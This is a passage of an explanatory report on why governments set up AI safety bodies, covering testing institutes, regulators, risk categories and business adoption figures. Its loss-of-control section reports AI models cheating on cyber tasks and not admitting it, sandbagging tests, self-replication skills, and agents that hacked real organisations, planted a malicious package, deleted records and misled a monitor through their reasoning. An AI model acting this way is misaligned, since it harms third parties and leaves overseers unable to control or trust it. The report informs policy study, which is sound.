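# Why governments set up dedicated bodies to oversee AI safety

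## What a government AI safety body is and how the case for one is built

In November 2023 the United Kingdom and the United States each announced a government institute to study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Other governments in Europe, Asia and North America followed, and Australia now plans a regulator that could punish companies for breaking safety rules. The term *dedicated body* covers any public organisation whose main task is the safety of AI systems, whether or not it has legal powers. It excludes *sector regulators*, which are existing authorities that oversee a single field, such as medicines, banking or aviation, and deal with AI as one concern among many.

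A *developer* is a company that builds an AI model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A hospital that buys the model to summarise patient notes is a user, and different rules may apply to it. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Governments at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, signed a declaration that defined the frontier as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" (quoted in Araujo, Fort and Guest, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). The models of 2023 are now far behind the frontier. American policy uses a narrower term, "covered frontier model", which *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order of June 2026, defines as a model whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold that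 officials set through classified tests. A model that leads the world in biology could therefore fall outside the definition if its cyber capabilities don't pass that threshold.

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Araujo and colleagues report that by May 2024, staff at the UK institute had tested whether models could help someone mount a cyberattack, supply expert knowledge of chemistry and biology that could be used for good or harm, or carry out sequences of actions that people might find hard to control. They had also tested whether users could trick models into bypassing their safeguards. Such tests help a government most when officials have decided beforehand what they will do if a model fails. Critics at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, say that companies can game some of these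 methods, and that officials learn little about a model's effects in a particular school or clinic by testing it in isolation.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human supervision, such as browsing websites, running code or sending email. An agent's error can do harm before anyone has checked its work, unlike a chatbot's bad advice, which someone has to follow first. Much of the recent alarm about AI concerns agents. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists incidents in which agents broke out of test environments, got into government systems and bypassed safeguards.

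### Four kinds of body

Governments have set up four quite different kinds of AI safety body, and a good argument for one kind may be weak for another.

A *testing institute*, or AI safety institute, examines advanced models and researches their risks, but it usually cannot compel companies to hand over their models or punish those that refuse. The UK's AI Security Institute is the best-known example. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, and add that its access to the models depends on developers' goodwill.

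An *AI safety regulator* can enforce AI companies' legal safety duties. One example is the European Union's AI Office, which opened in early 2024 after the EU passed its AI Act. Araujo and colleagues described it that year as regulating the whole AI market in the EU.

A *coordinating office* pulls together the AI work of other authorities. Australia's Office of AI, for example, sits in the prime minister's department. Its job is to coordinate the design of national AI standards and related work across government, according to *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) by the law firm Baker McKenzie.

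A *security agency* can test models in secret. In the United States, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, uses classified benchmarks to decide which models count as covered frontier models. Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly authorises no licensing requirement. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "We want access to all the models", as Defense One reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Outsiders have little means of judging the test results. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the testing framework was ready in August 2026, the White House would not disclose its contents, who had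 seen it or when companies would use it.

The boundaries are unclear in practice. Most of the NSA's work has nothing to do with AI safety, so strictly speaking only its *Super Intelligence Security Center* could count as a dedicated body ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI). The EU's regulator also has a safety unit that works much like a testing institute. And one country can have several bodies. In the US, the NSA runs classified tests while a civilian centre in the Commerce Department leads unclassified ones, according to the page on the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

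### From institutes to a regulator

The testing institute originated in Britain. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. It renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, the month of the Bletchley summit. The Biden administration announced a US institute the same month, but it was far smaller, with $10 million and about a dozen staff. Japan set up its own in February 2024.

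In an October 2024 policy brief, Araujo and colleagues called these three the "first wave" and found that all were technical government institutions with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their work centred on evaluations, and they also did research, helped to develop standards and cooperated with companies and other governments. Some of these similarities were in design rather than practice. At the time of the brief, only the UK had published substantial work on actual evaluations, and Japan's institute had announced that it would do no research and development of its own. The brief does not address why governments wanted these institutes.

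Singapore turned an existing research centre into its institute, while Canada and France set up new bodies. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to form an international network. Cavanaugh and Camilleri now count similar organisations in ten countries besides the UK.

Both governments then renamed their institutes. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, announced in June 2025 that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in 2026 it took its present name, CAISSI. Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name, which kept the initials the same. How much this changed the work is debatable. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, judged the role of the American body to be "more or less the same" after the first renaming, while Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about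 priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. Both can be right, since a body may keep running the same tests while its government wants the results for a different purpose.

Australia has moved fastest from testing towards enforcement. It announced an AI Safety Institute in 2025 and the Office of AI in July 2026. On 10 November 2026, after an OpenAI model got into a government health data portal, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a regulator that could impose significant penalties, as Xinhua reported in *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The regulator does not exist yet. In July the government expected to introduce legislation for its AI standards in parliament in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*.

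### Announced reasons, political motives and justifications

A government's announced reason is what it tells the public it is doing and why. When Australia announced its institute, for example, the industry minister, Tim Ayres, said that the country needed to keep people safe from "any malign uses of AI", and that the institute would let the government assess the technology's risks as they changed (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025).

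Political motives are the benefits a government hopes the decision will bring to itself or its standing, and they are often easy to see. Albanese told critics of the Australian plan that setting standards would "enhance our appeal to international investors" (Augusta-Margaret River Times, *Australia’s new AI plan puts big tech companies ahead of Aussies*). In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) describes a British government that presents itself as a global leader on AI regulation while it struggles to agree how far the rules should go or which risks they should address.

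A justification, unlike both of these, is an argument that would support the decision regardless of who made it or why. A government that founds an institute for prestige may still be right to do so, and a sincere minister may be wasting public money, so exposing a motive does not refute a justification. Motives do help predict what sort of body will result. A government that mainly wants to be seen to lead can get much of what it wants from a launch and a summit, so it has less reason to provide the unglamorous parts, such as inspectors and legal powers.

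### The argument in three premises

Advocates of dedicated bodies give many reasons, but most of them fit into one argument:

1. AI can cause serious harm.
2. Existing arrangements will not prevent enough of that harm.
3. A dedicated body would do better, at an acceptable cost.

If all three premises hold, a government has good reason to create a dedicated AI safety body. People tend to focus mostly on the first premise, as though a large enough danger were sufficient reason by itself.

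A grave harm does not by itself justify a new agency, as car safety shows. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards, a routine that ABC News describes in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) for comparison with AI. If a new type of car battery started catching fire in collisions and killing people, the country would not need a battery-fire agency, because the crash-test agency could add the battery to its tests and tighten the standard. If the agency couldn't do so because the law it works under doesn't mention batteries, the legislature could fix that with a one-page amendment. A new agency would need its own laboratory, would probably hire its engineers away from the old one, and might take years to run its first test. It would be worth having only if it prevented enough deaths beyond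 those the amendment would prevent to justify the expense.

The third premise therefore requires a comparison with the best available alternative, not with doing nothing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of any legal power to obtain models, to require companies to report incidents or to halt a release. These gaps strongly support the second premise in the UK. They support the third less strongly, because parliament could in principle give the missing powers to an existing authority.

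The word "enough" in the second premise also involves a value judgement. No arrangement prevents all harm, so somebody has to decide how much risk is tolerable, and testing cannot settle that. The first of the committee's ten gaps is that Britain has no definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds. The committee wants the government, answerable to parliament, to decide.

A government can accept only the first premise. The *Keep Australians safe* section of the National AI Plan, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, acknowledged the risks and made every organisation that develops or uses AI responsible for dealing with them. Otherwise, it relied on existing law, with targeted additions where needed. By November 2026 the same government wanted a regulator. The dangers had become more vivid by then, but the larger change seems to have been that the government was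 less confident that existing arrangements would be enough.

Most of the political dispute over Australia's Office of AI concerned the third premise. The Australian broadcaster SBS quoted the Greens senator David Shoebridge, who complained that the office would have no statutory powers and so would not deliver the protection that people had asked for. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, said that it would create "more bureaucracy" and slow the country's adoption of AI. Giving the office statutory powers would address Shoebridge's objection but strengthen Taylor's.

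All four kinds of body face that trade-off. Araujo and colleagues argue that sector agencies are better placed to handle AI's effects in their own fields, but that the most advanced models warrant a specialised body because they change so quickly and governments have so much catching up to do. They also think the first institutes gained from being small, expert and free of regulatory powers, which kept them clear of bureaucracy and political fights. This is a reasonable case for a testing institute, but it counts somewhat against turning the institute into a regulator, which would bring in those burdens. A voluntary scheme has the opposite weakness. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service warns that the American arrangement could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

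The answer may also differ from country to country. Companies based in the United States and China build most of the leading models, so British and Australian law can't directly govern much of their work. A US regulator could in principle oversee a model during training, but an Australian one would have to rely on companies' wish to do business in Australia. The Australian government's plan does this by imposing duties on every frontier AI company that operates there.

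## The risks these bodies are meant to address

The first premise, that AI can cause serious harm, covers five kinds of harm: deliberate misuse for cyberattacks, deliberate misuse for chemical or biological weapons, loss of control, systemic risk, and harm to individuals. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others, and a government can be convinced of one without accepting the rest.

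### How Britain's institute tests for danger

Much of the public evidence on these risks comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The broadest single source is its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems. The British government released the report on 18 December 2025 to "cut through hype and misinformation", in the words of its *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025). AISI planned regular editions, but no second one seems to have appeared by early December 2026. It has, however, published newer results on cyberattacks.

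AISI's methods differ by subject. It asks models to answer sets of questions, write laboratory instructions and attack simulated computer networks. Specialists also try to get past the models' safeguards by hand. Some studies compare volunteers who can use a model with volunteers who have only the internet. AISI normally ran each task ten times per model. Its charts, in which companies are not named, track the best model to date, so they show how the frontier moves but little about a typical product.

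AISI warns that its tests can overstate or understate what a model can do. A model that passes a simplified test may fail in real conditions, where cost and delay matter. But AISI's testers often lacked the access to retrain a model or the time to build the best tools around it, so a determined user might get more out of it than they did.

### Misuse for cyberattack

To break into a company's systems, an attacker has to find a weakness, write code that exploits it and then move from machine to machine towards something valuable. An AI model that can do one of these steps lets a skilled attacker take on more targets, and one that can do all of them lets people without those skills carry out attacks too.

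AISI grades its cyber tasks by the experience a human would need, from almost none to more than ten years. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of the apprentice-level tasks. Two years later they averaged 50%, and in 2025 a model completed an expert-level task for the first time. AISI also estimates how long each task would take a human expert. The length of task that a model can complete half the time rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling about every eight months.

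Those figures were soon out of date. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the doubling time at 4.7 months, and the two newest models had already exceeded that trend. The estimate is rough because AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. Only six tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and the best models now solve nearly all of them, so the test can barely measure those models' abilities.

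Simulated networks are harder to pass by luck because the model has to chain many steps together. In the 2025 report, models mostly failed after the easiest stage. On 1 December 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which covers tests on a network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's two Astra models broke through in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the country on digital defence, responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

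AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for that test, so a member of the public would not get the same help. However, anyone can download an *open-weight* model and remove its safeguards, and AISI found that the best open-weight model of June 2026 was only four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills.

It is harder to establish how much of this ability turns into damage. Attackers exploit only a small share of recorded flaws, and AI has helped software makers find and fix flaws much faster than before. In remarks for the launch of the NCSC's annual report in November 2026, its chief executive, Richard Horne, described major technology companies fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented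 rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

The surge in reported flaws is partly good news, because people usually report a flaw so that somebody can fix it. The low share of flaws that are exploited offers limited reassurance, because the number exploited would still double if the total doubled and the share stayed the same. A count of flaws also doesn't measure harm, since one flaw in a popular program can expose thousands of organisations while hundreds of obscure ones expose none.

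Reports of actual attacks are a better guide. At the start of November, Martin reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the discovery of flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). All of those attacks used weaknesses that defenders already knew about. So far, AI seems to have made ordinary attacks faster and cheaper. This fits the NCSC's forecast in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that attackers would gain speed, scale and efficiency while their goals stayed much the same.

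Governments treat AI safety as a public matter because the victims are often neither the developer nor its customer. A hospital can lose its records to an attacker using a model the hospital never bought. Power and water companies are also targets. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

### Misuse for chemical or biological weapons

Would-be poisoners and terrorists have long been able to find dangerous facts in libraries, but they have usually lacked the practical skill to make an experiment work. The fear is that an AI could teach them that skill. The user would ask for a procedure, try it, describe or photograph what went wrong, and ask again.

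AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one in biology and one in chemistry, and gave them to people with doctorates or similar experience. These experts averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models overtook the biology experts in early 2024 and by late 2025 scored up to 60% higher than them, which would mean a score of about 61%. On questions about failed experiments, the best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts. In mid-2025, they first beat experts at diagnosing problems from photographs.

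Studies with novices matter more than models' exam marks, because a good mark doesn't show that a model can help someone make a weapon. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a procedure for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet (the plausible range ran from 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are not the same as probability, so if one in five of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean that a little over half of the AI group had. AISI also reported that novices succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks when they could consult a model, and that those who consulted it more did better.

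Large gaps remain between these results and an attack. A terrorist would need materials, equipment, a way to produce enough of the agent and a way to spread it, all without getting caught. In the 2025 tests, models could find the right DNA sequences online but struggled to assemble them into a complete design. AISI sensibly keeps the details of its most dangerous tests secret, but this means outsiders can't check how close the tasks come to weapons work. Governments are still building tools to measure chemical risks. DualChem, a test meant to help US agencies judge the risk of models in chemistry, appeared only in October 2026, as FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

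Developers try to block harmful requests, and some have become much better at it. AISI's specialists needed ten minutes to defeat one model's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat those of a model released six months later. But for every system they tested, they found a method that worked across many harmful requests. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break; the difficulty depended on how much effort the developer had put into the defences.

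Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven areas in which the company disrupted malicious activity between December 2025 and August 2026. A disrupted attempt shows that someone wanted to do harm, but not whether the model would have helped them enough to succeed.

Governments have reason to get involved even if an AI model is unlikely to help anyone release a pathogen. Such a release could kill people in countries where nobody has ever used the model, and no developer could compensate them. Much of the knowledge needed to judge the danger is also secret and held by governments.

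### Loss of control

*Loss of control* means AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways people cannot reliably notice or stop. This can happen without anyone intending harm, for example if a developer trains a model to finish difficult tasks, the model learns to get round obstacles, and someone then connects it to real accounts and leaves it running overnight. In the worst case, people could never regain control. AISI calls that outcome uncertain, but severe enough to warrant close attention.

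For the 2025 report, AISI tested some of the skills a system would need to escape. It asked models to complete simplified versions of the steps involved in copying themselves to other computers, such as passing a bank's identity checks or renting computing power. On 11 such tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were better at getting money and computing power than at installing a copy and keeping it running, and AISI thought they would probably fail in real conditions.

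A separate worry is *sandbagging*, in which a model hides what it can do by deliberately doing badly on a test. AISI found that models could do this when told to. It also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for unprompted sandbagging and found none, though its method relied on models' written reasoning and would miss any sandbagging not mentioned there. By July 2026 there was evidence of a related problem. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI gave five frontier models a set of cyber tasks, and that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked.

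The most detailed evidence from outside the laboratory comes from an accident during cybersecurity exercises. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. An outside company had built the exercises, in which Claude had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the usual cyber safeguards were off.

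Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded the company's user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 put a package containing harmful code on PyPI, a public website where programmers download add-ons for the Python language. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model stopped its attack once it worked out that the target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran that moment.

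Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that everything was a simulation. It later changed its mind. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 record to make the signs of a real network clearer, the model acknowledged more possible harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless about the consequences. In a simulated repeat, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

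Anthropic saw no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempts to evade oversight. A search of roughly 481 million records found no other case as serious. Anthropic believes that properly isolating the exercises from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. Anthropic was judging its own products, though it has given the evaluation group METR wide access for an independent investigation.

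These models had been told to hack and hacked the wrong people, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But the operators did not intend these attacks and were slow to notice them. One break-in happened in January, and Anthropic discovered it in August. One of the company's newer monitoring systems would also have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the network as simulated.

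Government testers had the same problem. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber exercise from July 2026 that the institute ran 122 times with open internet access. In ten of those runs, agents acted without permission against real people and organisations, which shows that a safety body can create some of the risk it exists to study. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

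All these incidents happened during testing, and the four Anthropic cases arose in evaluations that the company regularly runs before it releases a model. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that risks now emerge earlier, during development. This strengthens the case for treating loss of control as a public matter, because customers can't protect themselves by refusing to buy a product that does its damage before it goes on sale.

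### Systemic risk

*Systemic risk* is harm that spreads because many organisations depend on the same or similar AI systems. A bank may be making a sound decision when it chooses a popular model, but it can't see how many other banks have chosen the same one. Only someone who can see the whole market could notice that a single fault in that model might stop them all.

The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" differently. In that law, it means a risk that comes from the most powerful general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model that helped one person build a weapon could pose a systemic risk in this sense even if no organisation depended on it.

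There is little direct evidence of the narrower kind. AISI examined more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI agents to financial services, and found that a growing share of new ones let agents take actions such as transferring assets, with the sharpest increase between June and July 2025. It could not tell how many firms used them. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that financial authorities have also raised concerns, including the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors threats to the world's financial system. Those concerns were about cyberattacks, however, so they may not point to a separate danger.

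### Harm to individuals

The remaining risks harm one person at a time. A hiring system may reject qualified applicants because it learned from biased past decisions. A chatbot may talk someone into a false belief, or give a frightened patient bad medical advice. None of these looks like a national emergency, but a widely used system can repeat the same mistake with millions of people.

Discrimination is the best documented of these harms, and AISI's report does not cover it. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested face-recognition software from around the world and found that, in one-to-one matching, many programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Those programs are now old, but the study shows why such harm needs an outside investigator, because a rejected applicant or a wrongly identified traveller sees only their own case, and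 discrimination shows up only when someone compares many cases.

To study manipulation, AISI measured people's political views before and after they talked with AI models. Larger models changed minds more, and extra training in persuasion increased persuasiveness even more than size did. The techniques that made models persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. AISI's survey of nearly 2,500 voters suggested that 13% of eligible voters had used chatbots for election research in the week before Britain's 2024 general election. However, AISI found no sign that the public had become worse informed. In an experiment on political knowledge, people who used AI ended up about as well informed as those who searched the internet.

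Some people also rely on chatbots emotionally. In a representative survey of 2,028 people in the UK, a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so daily. When Character.AI, which offers AI companions, went down in June 2025, posts on its users' forum rose to more than 30 times the normal rate, and many described anxiety or lost sleep. Forum users are hardly typical, and missing a service doesn't prove it was harmful. AISI had even less evidence on unsafe advice and referred only to recent high-profile cases.

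Governments have long addressed such harms through laws on discrimination, consumer protection and medicine, but it is disputed whether a specialised AI body should handle them.

### What the official mandates include

Governments have defined these risks differently. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas of risk, chosen partly for their potential to cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security. The American centre, CAISI, concentrates on what NIST calls "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Australia's AI Safety Institute has a much broader brief, which includes the effects of AI on families, communities and businesses, according to its *About us* page.

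The EU's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The accompanying code of practice lists four risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. When South Korea's science ministry opened its AI safety institute in November 2024, it cited risks from the technology's limitations, human misuse and loss of control.

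| Body | Cyberattack | Chemical or biological weapons | Loss of control | Systemic risk | Harm to individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | Named | Named | Named, under "autonomous systems" | Partly, under "societal resilience" | Manipulation and crime, but not discrimination |
| US: CAISSI | Named | Named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| EU: AI Office | Named | Named | Named | Named, in the law's wider sense | Manipulation and fundamental rights |
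| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Named, in tests of agents | Not named | Not named, though it studies how agents behave | Partly, as effects on the economy and society | Yes, mainly by supporting other regulators |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Only as "misuse" | Only as "misuse" | Named | Not named | Not named separately |

A body may work on risks that the table does not list for it. CAISI, the American body, also looks for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign AI systems, which overlaps with loss of control. But work on a named risk is easier to defend when budgets are tight, and the American list is very short.

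### From "safety" to "security"

The British and American lists of risks used to be broader. When the UK government renamed its institute in February 2025, it said the institute would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work on criminal misuse. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, presented the change as a way to protect citizens and help the economy grow. AISI's agenda also links security to growth, on the reasoning that people won't trust or adopt AI until its serious security risks are addressed.

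In the United States, the change was more political. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had removed references to AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from its agreement with the institute's outside partners. When Howard Lutnick renamed the institute that June, he complained that people had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation. The renamed body's mandate includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The main change was that it dropped other work, since the institute had already set up a taskforce on national security testing under President Biden. NIST says that more than ten agencies had joined the taskforce by May 2026.

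Critics object that these bodies put people who might be harmed later ahead of people being harmed today. In 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute protested that the British government had explicitly excluded bias from the scope of its AI institute. Discrimination already affects jobs, loans and policing, while nobody has yet carried out a mass killing with an AI-designed pathogen. A body that studies only extreme dangers may also lead ministers to think that the ordinary ones are under control.

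The usual reply is that other authorities cover those harms. Britain has an equality commission and a data-protection regulator, and Australia's institute lists privacy, consumer protection, online safety, workers' rights and anti-discrimination among the areas where existing law applies. This division of labour has some merit, since expertise in nerve agents doesn't help someone who has been unfairly refused a loan, and an equality regulator can investigate the lender without testing a frontier model.

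The reply is weaker for manipulation and emotional dependence. These can arise in a general-purpose chatbot that belongs to no particular sector, and studying them requires the model access and technical staff that a testing institute already has. Britain kept both subjects when it dropped bias, so it narrowed its institute's work less than the new name suggests. The American mandate doesn't mention manipulation or emotional dependence.

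## Widespread use in the economy as a reason for oversight

When Australia announced its AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025, one of the main reasons ministers gave was how widely AI is used. Ayres and Charlton wrote in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* that AI "touches on every part of government, the economy and people's lives", and that the country needed a body that could respond to its "pervasiveness and rapid evolution". They also hoped the institute would strengthen public confidence in AI and in the institutions that govern it. According to a transcript from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Ayres gave journalists another reason, which was that Australia had signed up to the idea at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

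By the time the institute opened on 2 June 2026, confidence had become the main theme. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, announced the opening at a business summit in Canberra. In his *Speech to AFR AI Summit*, he argued that a lack of trust was "the single greatest threat to our AI success", ahead of any shortage of talent, capital or energy.

A month earlier, the same minister had used AI's spread to argue against a central authority. In *Australian's attitudes to AI, trust and regulation*, Charlton said that because AI is "a horizontal embedded in every single part of our economy", a central authority would duplicate the work of existing regulators, each of which should treat AI as part of its own job. The institute would spot risks, make clear which agency was responsible for each, and provide technical help.

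The widespread use of AI can't settle much by itself if it can both support a new institute and count against a new regulator. One problem is that "AI is everywhere" is used to make three different arguments. The exposure argument is that the more people use AI, the more often it can hurt someone. The shared-failure argument is that if many organisations use the same model, they can all go wrong together. The trust argument is that people won't adopt AI unless they believe somebody is checking it. The evidence is much stronger for some of these arguments than for others, and they don't all support the same kind of body.

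### How many businesses use AI

Official figures for business use range from about a fifth to over a third, depending largely on the question.

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. Until November 2025, it asked whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). The bureau then began asking about "any of its business functions", and the figure jumped to about 17% with no sudden change in what firms were doing.

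In October 2026, following an executive order, the bureau changed the question again. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", wording that Willison (2026) quotes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The change seems to have confused few people, as the figure was 24.6% in the last survey with the old wording, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two, according to a table of the official data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

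Britain's national statistics office, the ONS, counts a business as an AI user if it reports using at least one AI technology, such as a language model, image generation or machine learning for data processing. The EU's statistics agency, Eurostat, takes a similar approach, and The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* gives its results for 2025. Eurostat's list includes text mining and speech recognition (EU Reporter, *Artificial intelligence*), so a company that automatically transcribes phone calls can count as a user even if it has no chatbot.

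| Survey | Who is counted | What counts as use | Latest figure | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, in Kent Applied | Businesses with employees | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 25.0% (to 1 November 2026) | 17.3% (to 16 November 2025) |
| UK: ONS | Businesses with 10 or more employees | At least one AI technology | About 35% (June 2026) | About 12% (September 2023) |
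| EU: Eurostat, in The Brussels Times | Businesses with 10 or more employees | At least one AI technology | 20% (2025) | 7.7% (2021) |

The levels in this table aren't comparable with each other, but use is growing in all three places. Interviewers telephoned 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026 for a separate British government survey, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026). The share using AI had risen from 16% to 32% in a year, according to Ingham's *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (2026).

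Senior executives give much higher figures. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. The ONS thinks executives take a broad view of the whole company, while the official surveys pick up more direct use. The size of the firms surveyed also affects the figures, since large firms are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on Census Bureau data for the winter of 2025–26, puts use at 18% of American firms, but 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

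### More use, more exposure

Even if an AI system's failure rate stays the same, it causes more harm as more people use it. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in every million conversations. At 10,000 conversations a day, this happens about once every 100 days. At 10 million, it happens about ten times a day, and a fault that would have gone unnoticed in a small product becomes a public health problem.

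However, the adoption figures are a poor measure of this exposure, because they count a hotel that uses AI to write its menus the same as a bank that uses it to refuse loans. Much of the use is also limited. In the UK, businesses that used AI had an average of 1.4 AI technologies in late 2023 and 1.6 in mid-2026, and only 10% of users with ten or more staff described their use as extensive. In the US, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the Census Bureau asked about. The executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

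Figures on business adoption may understate how widely AI is used at work. The ONS found that 55% of working people in Great Britain used AI for work or education, while only 35% of businesses reported using it. Some of the gap is due to the first figure including education, but the ONS suggests that staff may also be using AI tools on their own initiative. Neither employers nor the regulators that inspect them can check the output of tools they don't know about.

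Some of the most alarming harm from AI doesn't depend on adoption. *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the breach prompted Australia's planned regulator. The breach would have been just as serious if no Australian business had ever bought an AI product. The planned duties fit that kind of danger because they would fall on the companies behind the models, not on businesses that only use them, such as a florist with a chatbot. According to Xinhua, frontier AI companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep security controls in place throughout development and use, and notify the government quickly of incidents.

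Exposure from ordinary use is therefore a good reason for more oversight, but mainly where AI is used. If banks use more AI to decide on loans, the banking regulator needs to examine more AI. Australia's government divided up much of its work this way in July 2026. In its safety priorities, it asked one minister to look at shops that use AI to set prices from surveillance of their customers, and the attorney-general to draw up rules for automated decisions in federal agencies.

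### When many organisations share one model

The risk of many AI systems failing together is a better reason for someone to monitor their use across the whole economy. If 100 hospitals each had their own AI system for scheduling operations, and each system failed on 1% of days independently of the others, an average of one hospital would have a failure each day. On more than a third of days there would be no failures, and five or more hospitals would have failures on the same day only about once in 300 days. The chance of all 100 failing on the same day would be one in 10^200.

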